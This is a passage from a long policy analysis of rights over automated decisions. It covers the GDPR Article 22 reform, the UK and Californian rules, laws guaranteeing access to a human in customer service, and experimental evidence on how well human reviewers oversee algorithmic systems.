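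According to Barczentewicz, the clause on necessity now appears only in recital 38, not in the article itself. Under that recital, the fact that a human could also take the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it. EDRi was right that the Council had retreated from the Commission's text, but by May the most consequential part of the proposal was still there in a weaker form. A recital cannot override an article, but it can guide a court in interpreting an unclear word such as "necessary".

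The fourth draft did not change recital 38 or the amendment of Article 22, according to the explanatory table in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June from the Council's presidency. The note's long list of ways in which the draft simplifies the GDPR does not include automated decisions, so the presidency evidently did not regard what remained as a major reform.

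Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The agreed text is document 14756/26, and it runs to 179 pages. Ambassadors had discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The position covers cookies, pseudonymised data, trade secrets and the reporting of security incidents. It also contains several provisions that affect people's control over automated systems:

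- A new article would let companies develop and operate AI with personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interest", without consent, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. People would keep a right to object to the use of their data for AI, whatever its legal basis.
- Companies could more easily refuse requests from people who want to see their data, if the requests are unfounded or excessive.
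- A website would have to wait at least four months before it asked again for a consent that the user had refused.

The right to object in the first point concerns the use of a person's data, but it does not entitle them to have a human make a particular decision about them.

The June draft is a good guide to the governments' view of Article 22, but the October text may differ, since governments reopened other parts of the GDPR over the summer. In June, for example, the presidency had rejected a separate article on AI and legitimate interest and left the matter to a recital, but the October position includes such an article. Document 14756/26 is therefore a safer source than the earlier drafts for the exact wording on automated decisions.

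None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick, which cites a report by the news site netzpolitik.org. Negotiations can start only once Parliament has settled its position. A joint draft published by two parliamentary committees in June 2026 largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the file, so the draft may not predict the vote well.

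### Would the change matter?

Supporters of the Commission's text can argue that Article 22 already permits automated decisions under conditions, and that a rule should say plainly what it allows. Their stronger argument is that if automation counts as necessary for a contract only when no human could take the decision, the contract exception covers hardly anything, because a human could take almost any decision given enough money and time. Lawmakers clearly meant the exception to cover something. Barczentewicz calls the clarification the Commission's most useful one. Customers who want a small loan late at night might agree, and under the Commission's text they would still have the right to human intervention afterwards.

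EDRi considers Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions, and the proposal would have weakened it. The wider contract exception would cover jobs, loans, insurance and rented homes, where people have most to lose, because all of these involve contracts. A contract may require a decision, but it rarely requires that a machine make it. If an automated decision can count as "necessary" even when a human could make it, it is hard to say what the word still excludes. The Commission's recital said that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive, but this limit did not require comparing those methods with a human decision.

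There is also little evidence about the likely effects. In its June note, the presidency acknowledges that the lack of an impact assessment made the whole proposal harder to examine. A European Trade Union Institute study has since concluded that the Omnibus would weaken workers' data protection rights (reported by Turki, 2026, in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage). Limits on access requests could matter as much to workers as the wording of Article 22. Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights at work, and a worker who cannot find out that software made a decision will struggle to challenge it.

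The change from a right to a conditional permission probably matters less than the dispute about it suggests. If companies may automate decisions "only where" an exception applies, all other automated decisions are still forbidden, whether or not anyone objects. This is clearer than the present wording, which left the point unsettled until the SCHUFA judgment. The loss would be partly symbolic, although a judge might read exceptions to a right more narrowly than conditions on a permission.

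Under the necessity clause, a bank in Marta's case could stop asking for consent and could then close the other route to a loan. Moving the clause to a recital reduces this risk without removing it, because the bank's lawyers would certainly cite the recital.

Article 70 of the GDPR already makes the EDPB responsible for specifying the criteria for decisions based on profiling, although Barczentewicz separately criticises the Council's draft for giving the Board this task. The amendment updates Article 70's reference to Article 22, because the exceptions move from the second paragraph of Article 22 to the first.

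### Britain: permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since departed from its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June 2025, replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026.

An organisation in Britain can now take most significant decisions by software alone if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. The decision no longer has to be necessary for a contract, authorised by a specific law or based on explicit consent. Restrictions similar to the old ones still apply to sensitive data, so an insurer that feeds medical records into a fully automated decision needs either explicit consent or a basis in law and substantial public interest.

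The safeguards apply to every significant decision of this kind. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also defines a "solely" automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, a definition that EU law leaves to guidelines and courts. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so a later government could widen or narrow the rule without a new Act.

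In Britain, Marta's bank could automatically reject her loan application, relying on its legitimate interest in lending efficiently. She could ask for a human review afterwards, but she could not insist that a human make the decision in the first place. This changes little for people who would have clicked "I agree" anyway. It disadvantages those who would have refused, and those who never challenge a decision because they do not know that they can. Supporters of the Act could reply that a consent box most people tick without reading was never much protection, and that a duty to inform people and review decisions protects them better, though how much better depends on the quality of the review.

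### California: an opt-out with exceptions

California also allows automated decisions by default, but lets people refuse them in advance. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, issued the rules. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part that covers it.

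California's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. They do not cover advertising. A system with a human reviewer is exempt only if the reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the one in the European guidelines, but California's is binding.

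A business has to notify people before it uses such a system on them, explain what the system does, and offer an opt-out. There are three main exceptions:

- The business lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.
- It uses the system only to assess how well someone would perform, for a hiring or admissions decision.
- It uses the system only to allocate work or set pay.

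For the second and third exceptions, the system must also work for its purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate.

The first exception lets a business offer a proper appeal instead of the opt-out, which leaves applicants in much the same position as in Britain. The second removes the opt-out from many of the hiring screens that raise the problem of shared models. A test that predicts performance reasonably well and does not discriminate could still reject the same applicant at every employer that uses it, and she would have no right to have a person assess her instead.

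| Rules | Can the person refuse in advance? | Can she get a human afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the organisation relies on her consent | Yes under contract or consent; under a specific law, it depends on that law |
| Commission's Omnibus proposal | Less often, because more decisions would fall under the contract exception | As under the GDPR |
| United Kingdom, since February 2026 | Generally only if the decision uses sensitive data and relies on her consent | Yes |
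| California, compliance due by January 2027 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, if the business relies on the appeal exception |

Marta might not benefit from California's opt-out, even though lending is on the list. The state's privacy law applies only to businesses whose revenue or data use exceeds certain thresholds. It also exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what a bank collects when someone applies for a loan.

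## The right to reach a human or use a non-digital route

Someone who refuses an automated decision needs a human alternative, meaning a way to get the same service or decision from a person without going through the algorithmic system. People also need to reach a human when nobody is deciding anything about them. For example, a customer with a wrong electricity bill may only want to explain the mistake to someone who understands it, and Article 22 of the GDPR gives her no right to do that.

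### What a human alternative needs

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a non-binding white paper, describes such an alternative in unusual detail for an official document. Under the last of its five principles, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", people should be able to opt out of an automated system at the start and deal with a person instead, where appropriate. Human consideration and fallback apply later, if the system fails or someone wants to appeal.

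An alternative to the automated route is easy to offer on paper, but it is useful only if people know about it, it costs them no more, it is available in time, and the human they reach can act on their case.

The Blueprint calls for a brief, clear notice that people may opt out, with instructions that are easy to find. A phone number five pages deep in a help site would not meet this standard.

Reaching a human or using a non-digital route can take effort as well as money. Colorado once required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone and had no human option readily available, so people without a smartphone could not get the benefit. EU law addresses one narrow part of this problem. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 bars traders from charging customers more than the basic phone rate when they call about a contract, but it does not limit how long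 they wait on hold.

How quickly human help must arrive depends on what the person stands to lose. A tenant locked out by a faulty card reader needs a building manager who can open the door right away. For systems that can withhold wages or interrupt healthcare, the Blueprint calls for immediate human help, if possible before the harm occurs.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. In one of the Blueprint's examples, hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. She found out what had gone wrong and reached doctors, but they were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief. The White House therefore asked that the new decision take effect throughout the system and that the organisation reverse whatever the old one caused.

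The Blueprint also recommends that organisations publish how many people choose the human route and their average and longest waits. Without these figures, outsiders can check little besides the notice.

### The federal memoranda

The Blueprint's principle briefly became binding on US federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued memorandum M-24-10 on 28 March 2024. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the memorandum's safeguards directly to the Blueprint. Its co-author Sorelle Friedler also co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum.

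OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) required agencies to let people conveniently opt out of AI "in favor of a human alternative" when the AI affected their rights, for example by helping to decide who got a benefit. The opt-out had to be prominent and accessible. Agencies also had to notify people of adverse decisions that resulted from the AI and offer timely human consideration to anyone who wanted to appeal.

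The opt-out had broad exceptions. Agencies had to provide it only "where practicable", and not at all if they used the AI solely against fraud, cyberattacks or crime. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the requirement if it would cause undue hardship, or if the human alternative would be less fair than the software. The fairness waiver has some justification, because human clerks can discriminate too. But it let the agency make a choice for everyone that the opt-out was supposed to leave to each person.

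Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, so the general opt-out was in full effect for about four months.

Friedler and Selbst find the continuity between the two memoranda more striking than the differences. Agencies must still follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI and stop using systems that fall short. The structure is similar, but freedom of choice is one of the areas that changed most. In M-25-21, OMB kept timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", but dropped the general opt-out. Only pilot programmes now let people choose whether to take part, and only "when possible". OMB also removed notice of adverse AI decisions from the minimum practices. Other laws may still require notice, but where none does, a person can have a right to appeal an AI decision without knowing that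 it exists.

### Facial recognition at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, uses cameras to compare travellers' faces with the photographs on their identity documents. Under its policy, travellers may decline, and an officer then checks the document by eye.

A human check should be easy to offer at an airport checkpoint, because an officer is already there, the check takes seconds, and the officer has the authority to let the traveller through. The World Privacy Forum's *Initial Analysis of the new U.S. governance for Federal Agency use* noted that M-24-10 classed biometrics as a use that affects rights, which made its opt-out rules relevant. DataGuidance reported that the White House presented the memorandum as letting travellers refuse TSA facial recognition without delay or losing their place in line. M-25-21 contains no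 such rule, so travellers now depend mainly on TSA's own policy.

The first condition is the one that fails. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined face scans by Customs and Border Protection, a sister agency of the TSA. It found that notices were sometimes missing or out of date and told travellers little about how to opt out. For *Comply to Fly?* (2025), the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, collected travellers' accounts of TSA checkpoints, and most respondents reported that no officer had told them they could decline. People who dislike the cameras are more likely to respond, so the result can't be generalised to all travellers. Still, a sign that people pass while taking out their passports is weak notice, and even a traveller who has read it must tell a uniformed officer that she declines the scan, with a queue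 behind her.

### California's AB 1609

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers private companies with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. The chapter's title, "Customer Service Chatbots", is a little misleading, because the chapter also covers companies that have only a traditional phone menu.

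According to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a covered business has these main duties:

- On every channel where it offers customer service, it must give customers a simple way to ask for a person during regular business hours.
- It must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or else give them a specific appointment within one business day. Pharmacies may instead return a call within one business hour.
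- Once the customer has reached someone, it must try in good faith to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and all waits together to an hour.
- If it sells online and has a customer service phone line, it must post the number clearly on its website.

A business with no phone line does not have to open one, and the 15-minute limit does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail.

A business meets the "good faith" requirement by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to achieve compliance, so a 40-minute wait is not necessarily a violation. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and other events beyond the company's control.

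Only public prosecutors can enforce the Act. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text is unclear on whether every caller counts as a separate violation, which would make the penalty serious for a company of this size, or a bad month counts as one, which would make it trivial.

The exemptions cover hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, lines reserved for business customers, and telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules. The definition of "services" also excludes any with a free version, so someone locked out of a free social media account probably has no claim. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, calls the exempt industries the worst offenders, although he overstates the list by including all utilities.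 He adds that customers will struggle to gather evidence because California bans recording a call without the consent of both sides.

If Marta, the loan applicant from the previous section, lived in California and her bank were large enough, the Act would let her ask to speak to someone there. She could not use it to reach a person at the credit agency whose score led to her rejection. The bank employee would not have to reconsider anything, because the Act defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support and does not require the agent to have authority to fix the problem. Doctorow argues that many call-centre workers must follow scripts that rarely lead to a solution. A company could staff its 15-minute line entirely with such workers.

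### Who opposed it, and what they got

The bill originally set a much tighter limit. In January 2026, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the bill's author, announced a right to a live representative within five minutes. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the response times too rigid and said that gaps in enforcement undermined the bill's goals. The version history on CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that later versions raised the limit to 15 minutes, added the words "good faith effort" and removed a required complaints process.

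The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) lists ten supporters and 22 opponents. The sponsor was a district of the Communications Workers of America, and all but one of the other supporters were also labour organisations, which have an interest in customer service jobs as well as in customers. Most of the opponents were banks, insurers, travel companies, debt collectors and technology firms.

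In the main opposition letter, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, and its allies argued that a time limit pushes employees to hurry and that a company must be free to answer a fraud report before a routine question. They also argued that a secure website can be better than a phone call for verifying someone's identity, and that customers would pay for the extra staff. Another opponent, Internet Works, warned that offering a chatbot to a few users could trigger expensive duties towards all users, so companies would fall back on static help pages.

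Some of these objections are persuasive, since a strict five-minute rule would have treated a stolen card and a question about opening hours alike. But the final text meets several of them. A company can schedule an appointment for the routine question, and it can offer human help by chat instead of by phone. CalChamber also won a clearer test of who counts as a Californian, a list of emergencies that includes power and network outages, and a wider exemption for business lines. It did not get lower fines with a chance to correct the violation first, or a rule that customers must try the chatbot before they can ask for a person. The refusal of the chatbot rule matters more for choice, because under that rule the company's software would have controlled when a customer had tried hard enough to reach a person.

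### Knowing that it is a machine

Customers who believe they are already talking to a person will not ask for one. AB 1609 therefore forbids covered businesses from presenting a customer service chatbot as a human, and requires them to disclose clearly that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled. An earlier California law, from 2018, only prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it does not cover a chatbot that handles a refund.

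Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the first interaction. The rule does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

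Article 50 applies much more widely than the Californian duty because it has no revenue threshold and is not limited to customer service. But it does not give people a right to an alternative, so a tenant whose council offers only a chatbot will be told that it is a chatbot and will still have to use it.

### Financial services and Spanish call centres

EU law does add the missing right for financial services sold at a distance, for example through a website or an app. Under Directive 2023/2673, if the firm uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, the consumer can request and obtain human intervention before she signs. After the contract begins, she has this right only "in justified cases". The person must speak the language in which the firm gave her the information about the contract, so the firm cannot save money by offering someone who doesn't speak it.

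The directive sets no time limit. Where a law on a particular product already has its own rules on explanations, as with most consumer loans, those rules apply instead, so the directive mostly matters for products without such rules. The person only has to explain the product and need not have any say over whether the firm accepts the customer.

Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service is closer to AB 1609 and stricter on time. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water and transport. These companies may not rely on answering machines or chatbots alone, and they must connect customers to a person on request.

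| Law | Who must offer a human | How soon | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1609, California | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue, with exemptions | Good-faith effort: 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Directive 2023/2673, EU | Firms that sell financial services through online tools | No limit | National rules due to apply since 19 June 2026 |
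| Law 10/2025, Spain | Large companies and providers of basic services | Three minutes for 95% of calls | In force since December 2025; companies have until late December 2026 to adapt |

None of the three has been running long enough to show whether people reach a human faster or get more problems solved.

### What the staff would cost

Suppose a company handles a million customer contacts a year. If customers ask for a person in 3% of these contacts and each conversation lasts 20 minutes, employees spend 10,000 hours a year on them, the work of about six full-time staff at 1,600 hours each. If customers ask in 30% of contacts, it takes 100,000 hours, or about 63 staff.

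The percentage depends partly on the company. Doctorow tells firms that fear the expense that they can avoid it by making fewer mistakes, and that customers will choose their chatbots anyway if the chatbots are as good as the firms claim. But a company can also get from 30% to 3% by hiding the button. That saves it just as much money, so a rule about access has to cover notice as well.

A limit on waiting time raises staffing costs because customers call at irregular intervals. Suppose the company is open ten hours a day for 250 days a year. The 30,000 customers who want a person average 12 an hour, and each employee can serve three an hour, so on average four employees are busy. If only four are on duty, they never clear the queues that form when many customers call at once. The company therefore has to pay for some idle time, and a shorter permitted wait requires more of it.

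The amounts come from Erlang C, the standard formula for call-centre queues. The calculation assumes that calls arrive at random around a steady average and vary in length, and that nobody hangs up.

| Employees on duty | Full-time staff needed | Callers who wait over 15 minutes | Callers who wait over 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3 | The queue keeps growing | The queue keeps growing |
| 5 | 7.8 | 26% | 48% |
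| 6 | 9.4 | 6% | 21% |
| 7 | 10.9 | 1% | 9% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 0.3% | 3% |

To answer 95% of callers within three minutes, as in Spain, the company needs eight people on duty and twice the staff that the simple sum suggested. A 15-minute limit is much cheaper. Larger desks also need proportionally fewer extra staff, because bursts of calls even out when there are more callers. If 30% of customers ask for a person, 43 employees on duty instead of 40 are enough to keep waits of over 15 minutes to about 6%, which raises the total from 63 full-time staff to about 67. The proportional burden is heaviest for a small human desk, which supports some revenue threshold, though perhaps not one as high as $500 million.

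Real demand also peaks at certain times, such as Monday mornings or the day after a billing error. CalChamber warned that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times unless callbacks and appointments counted as compliance. Under the enacted version, a next-day appointment counts, so a company can move the Monday rush to Tuesday afternoon. That removes much of the extra cost, but the customer may have to wait a day.

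### Who wants a human, and for what

The California debate relied on two surveys, both quoted second-hand by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In one, by the polling group Data for Progress, 70% of Americans found it frustrating to deal with automated phone systems instead of live staff. In the other, a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a live person than use an AI assistant immediately.

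The first result is partly about phone menus, which people hated long before chatbots. The second is less impressive once waiting times are considered. Of the 81%, only 12% would wait more than five minutes, and another 16% would wait 11 minutes or more, which together is about 23% of everyone who answered. Most people in this survey wanted a human almost at once, and California's 15 minutes would be too long for them. The survey also dates from 2024, and chatbots have improved a great deal since.

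Neither survey shows which tasks people want a human for, but experiments give some indication. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as dating advice, than for ones that seemed objective, such as financial advice. But Jin, Walker and Reczek found in *Avoiding Embarrassment Online* (2024) that shoppers buying something embarrassing tended to prefer a chatbot to a human, as long as it was clearly a chatbot.

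So the demand for a human seems to depend on what people need done. That favours giving people the option of a human over banning chatbots, and it also makes the 3% and the 30% in the staffing example hard to predict. A parcel firm's customers mostly want to know where their parcel is. A benefits office will get more people whose circumstances do not fit the form, and they would be harmed most if they lost patience and gave up.

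### Services without a screen

Some people need a route that involves no device. The Declaration does not guarantee one, and voters and campaigners have made the stronger demands.

In June 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved adding a right to "digital integrity" to the cantonal constitution. It expressly includes a right to an offline life, protection against the misuse of data and a right to be forgotten. Neuchâtel approved its own right to digital integrity in November 2024 with more than 91%. These majorities are very large, but voters were approving a package of attractive principles with no stated cost and no requirement to keep any particular service counter open. Fundamental rights in a cantonal constitution mainly bind the canton and its communes, so a Geneva resident could invoke the right against a public office that accepts applications only online, but would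 have much less chance of success against her bank.

In Germany the digital rights group Digitalcourage campaigns against *Digitalzwang* (digital compulsion). It wants the constitution to guarantee access to basic services without having to use a particular device or platform. One case that has contributed to the campaign is the national railway's discount card, which Deutsche Bahn stopped issuing in plastic in June 2024. Customers without a smartphone can use a printed substitute. The constitutional guarantee has not been adopted and would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament.

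Any such guarantee is difficult to keep because a counter has fixed costs. If an office costs €200,000 a year and 20,000 people use it, the cost is €10 per person. When 18,000 of them move to the app, the cost rises to €100 per person, and closing the office starts to seem sensible. Yet the 2,000 who remain probably include many who cannot switch. The White House anticipated part of this problem by asking organisations to maintain the human fallback for as long as the automated system is in use, regardless of how many people rely on the fallback.

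German courts have meanwhile used data protection law to give non-digital access narrower protection. In July 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt ruled that Deutsche Bahn could not require an email address or mobile number from people buying discounted tickets at a counter, because the company did not need that information to transport them. The ruling helps passengers who have neither, but it does not require Deutsche Bahn to keep its ticket counters open.

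## What human review adds and when it fails

Human review means that someone examines an algorithmic system's output and has the authority to change it. An employee who can only read a refusal aloud is little help to the person refused. The Declaration's signatories promise to enable human supervision of all outcomes that affect people's safety and fundamental rights, and EU law relies heavily on the idea that a person who checks a machine will catch its mistakes. In experiments, however, people often miss those mistakes and sometimes overrule the machine when it is right.

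### What the AI Act requires, and from when

Article 14 of the AI Act is the EU's most detailed general rule on human oversight. It covers high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and welfare benefits, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the current text, suppliers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

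- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt if the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

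Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a human to review every decision or gives a rejected applicant the right to have a human review hers.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for uses such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

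Many systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a supplier puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but private companies have no such deadline. An employer could buy a hiring tool launched in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. Most software changes often, so how many systems stay exempt depends largely on which updates count as significant.

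### Deferring to the machine, or to one's own beliefs

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because somebody is supposedly checking them. Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that their oversight works. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it does not say how a supplier should prove this.

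*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People follow incorrect advice, and they miss problems that the system did not flag. A reviewer may also accept bad advice because it fits what they already believe. Researchers call this selective adherence, and it can happen with advice from any source.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested separately whether people defer to machines as such and whether they favour advice that matches stereotypes. Dutch participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts, with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert in either of two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, which suggests they were not deferring to machines as such. In the second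 experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants had become more careful after a recent scandal in which Dutch tax authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm while wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. If they are right, reviewers can learn caution from such a scandal.

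The two problems need different remedies. A recruiter who trusts every score needs more time and other sources of information. More freedom to overrule the software may make things worse if a recruiter accepts only the scores that suit his prejudices, and his employer needs to check which scores he overrules.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. Its study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and played a game that tested whether they would repay money.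 The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" model that considered both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

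The warning did not solve the problem. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they discriminated against women instead. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italian applicants. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

But participants did not follow either model very closely. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They also say that participants followed the generic model more when it shared their preferences, but their analysis supports this only weakly. Participants' preferences affected their choices about equally with either model or with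 none, so the model's bias seems to have been added to their own.

Most of the professionals in the experiment would have earned more by always following the model, even when it discriminated, so they had little reason to correct it. Real employers can create the same incentive, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

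### Newer experiments in hiring and medicine

An American experiment found much stronger deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs with help from simulated language models. The main candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had neutral AI or none, according to the University of Washington (2025). When the AI was severely biased, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

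The candidates were equally qualified, which may explain part of the gap between 90% and 55%. Someone with no reason to prefer either candidate loses nothing by following the AI, so the result does not show that people would pass over a clearly better applicant. But close calls are common in hiring, and a biased tool can do a lot of damage in these cases even if no single decision looks wrong.

Medical experiments can compare a reviewer's answer with a correct one. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings by inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%. Very experienced radiologists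 did better, but their share still fell from 82% to 46%.

Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT, using the now outdated GPT-4o model. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got some suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. The second group scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician.

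The newsletter AI-Rx puts the difference at 14 percentage points, compared with a score of 84.9% in the first group. It wrongly presents this as the effect of using AI, when both groups had access to it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation that compared the decisions of 223 health professionals with and without AI. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

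### When a reviewer changes the outcome

Reviewers sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, describes a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave staff some incorrect risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them reasons for doubt that did not depend on the score.

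Independent information of this kind is probably the most important condition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for oversight, uses the example of software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The main risk is that a candidate gets a lower score than her suitability warrants. A reviewer who sees only the score cannot notice this, so he would need to watch the recording.

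It also helps if the reviewer reaches a view before seeing the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Explanations are less dependable. They help when checking an answer is easy compared with working one out alone, but they can also make people trust a wrong answer more. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of a biased answer, although the estimates are very imprecise.

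Careful review takes time. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At ten minutes each, reviewing 300,000 claims would take 50,000 hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort.

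Reviewers must also be able to overrule the system without getting into trouble. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in only about 0.6% of cases. A rate this low could mean that the software was usually right, but researchers found that staff lacked time and feared repercussions from their supervisors. Most busy reviewers will accept a result if they can do so with one click but have to write a justification to change it.

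These conditions resemble the test for meaningful involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, but meeting them costs money, and organisations often automate to cut costs.

### Robodebt: leaving the correction to the citizen

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government saves money by cutting human review. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. But benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, so the method was unreliable for anyone with irregular work.

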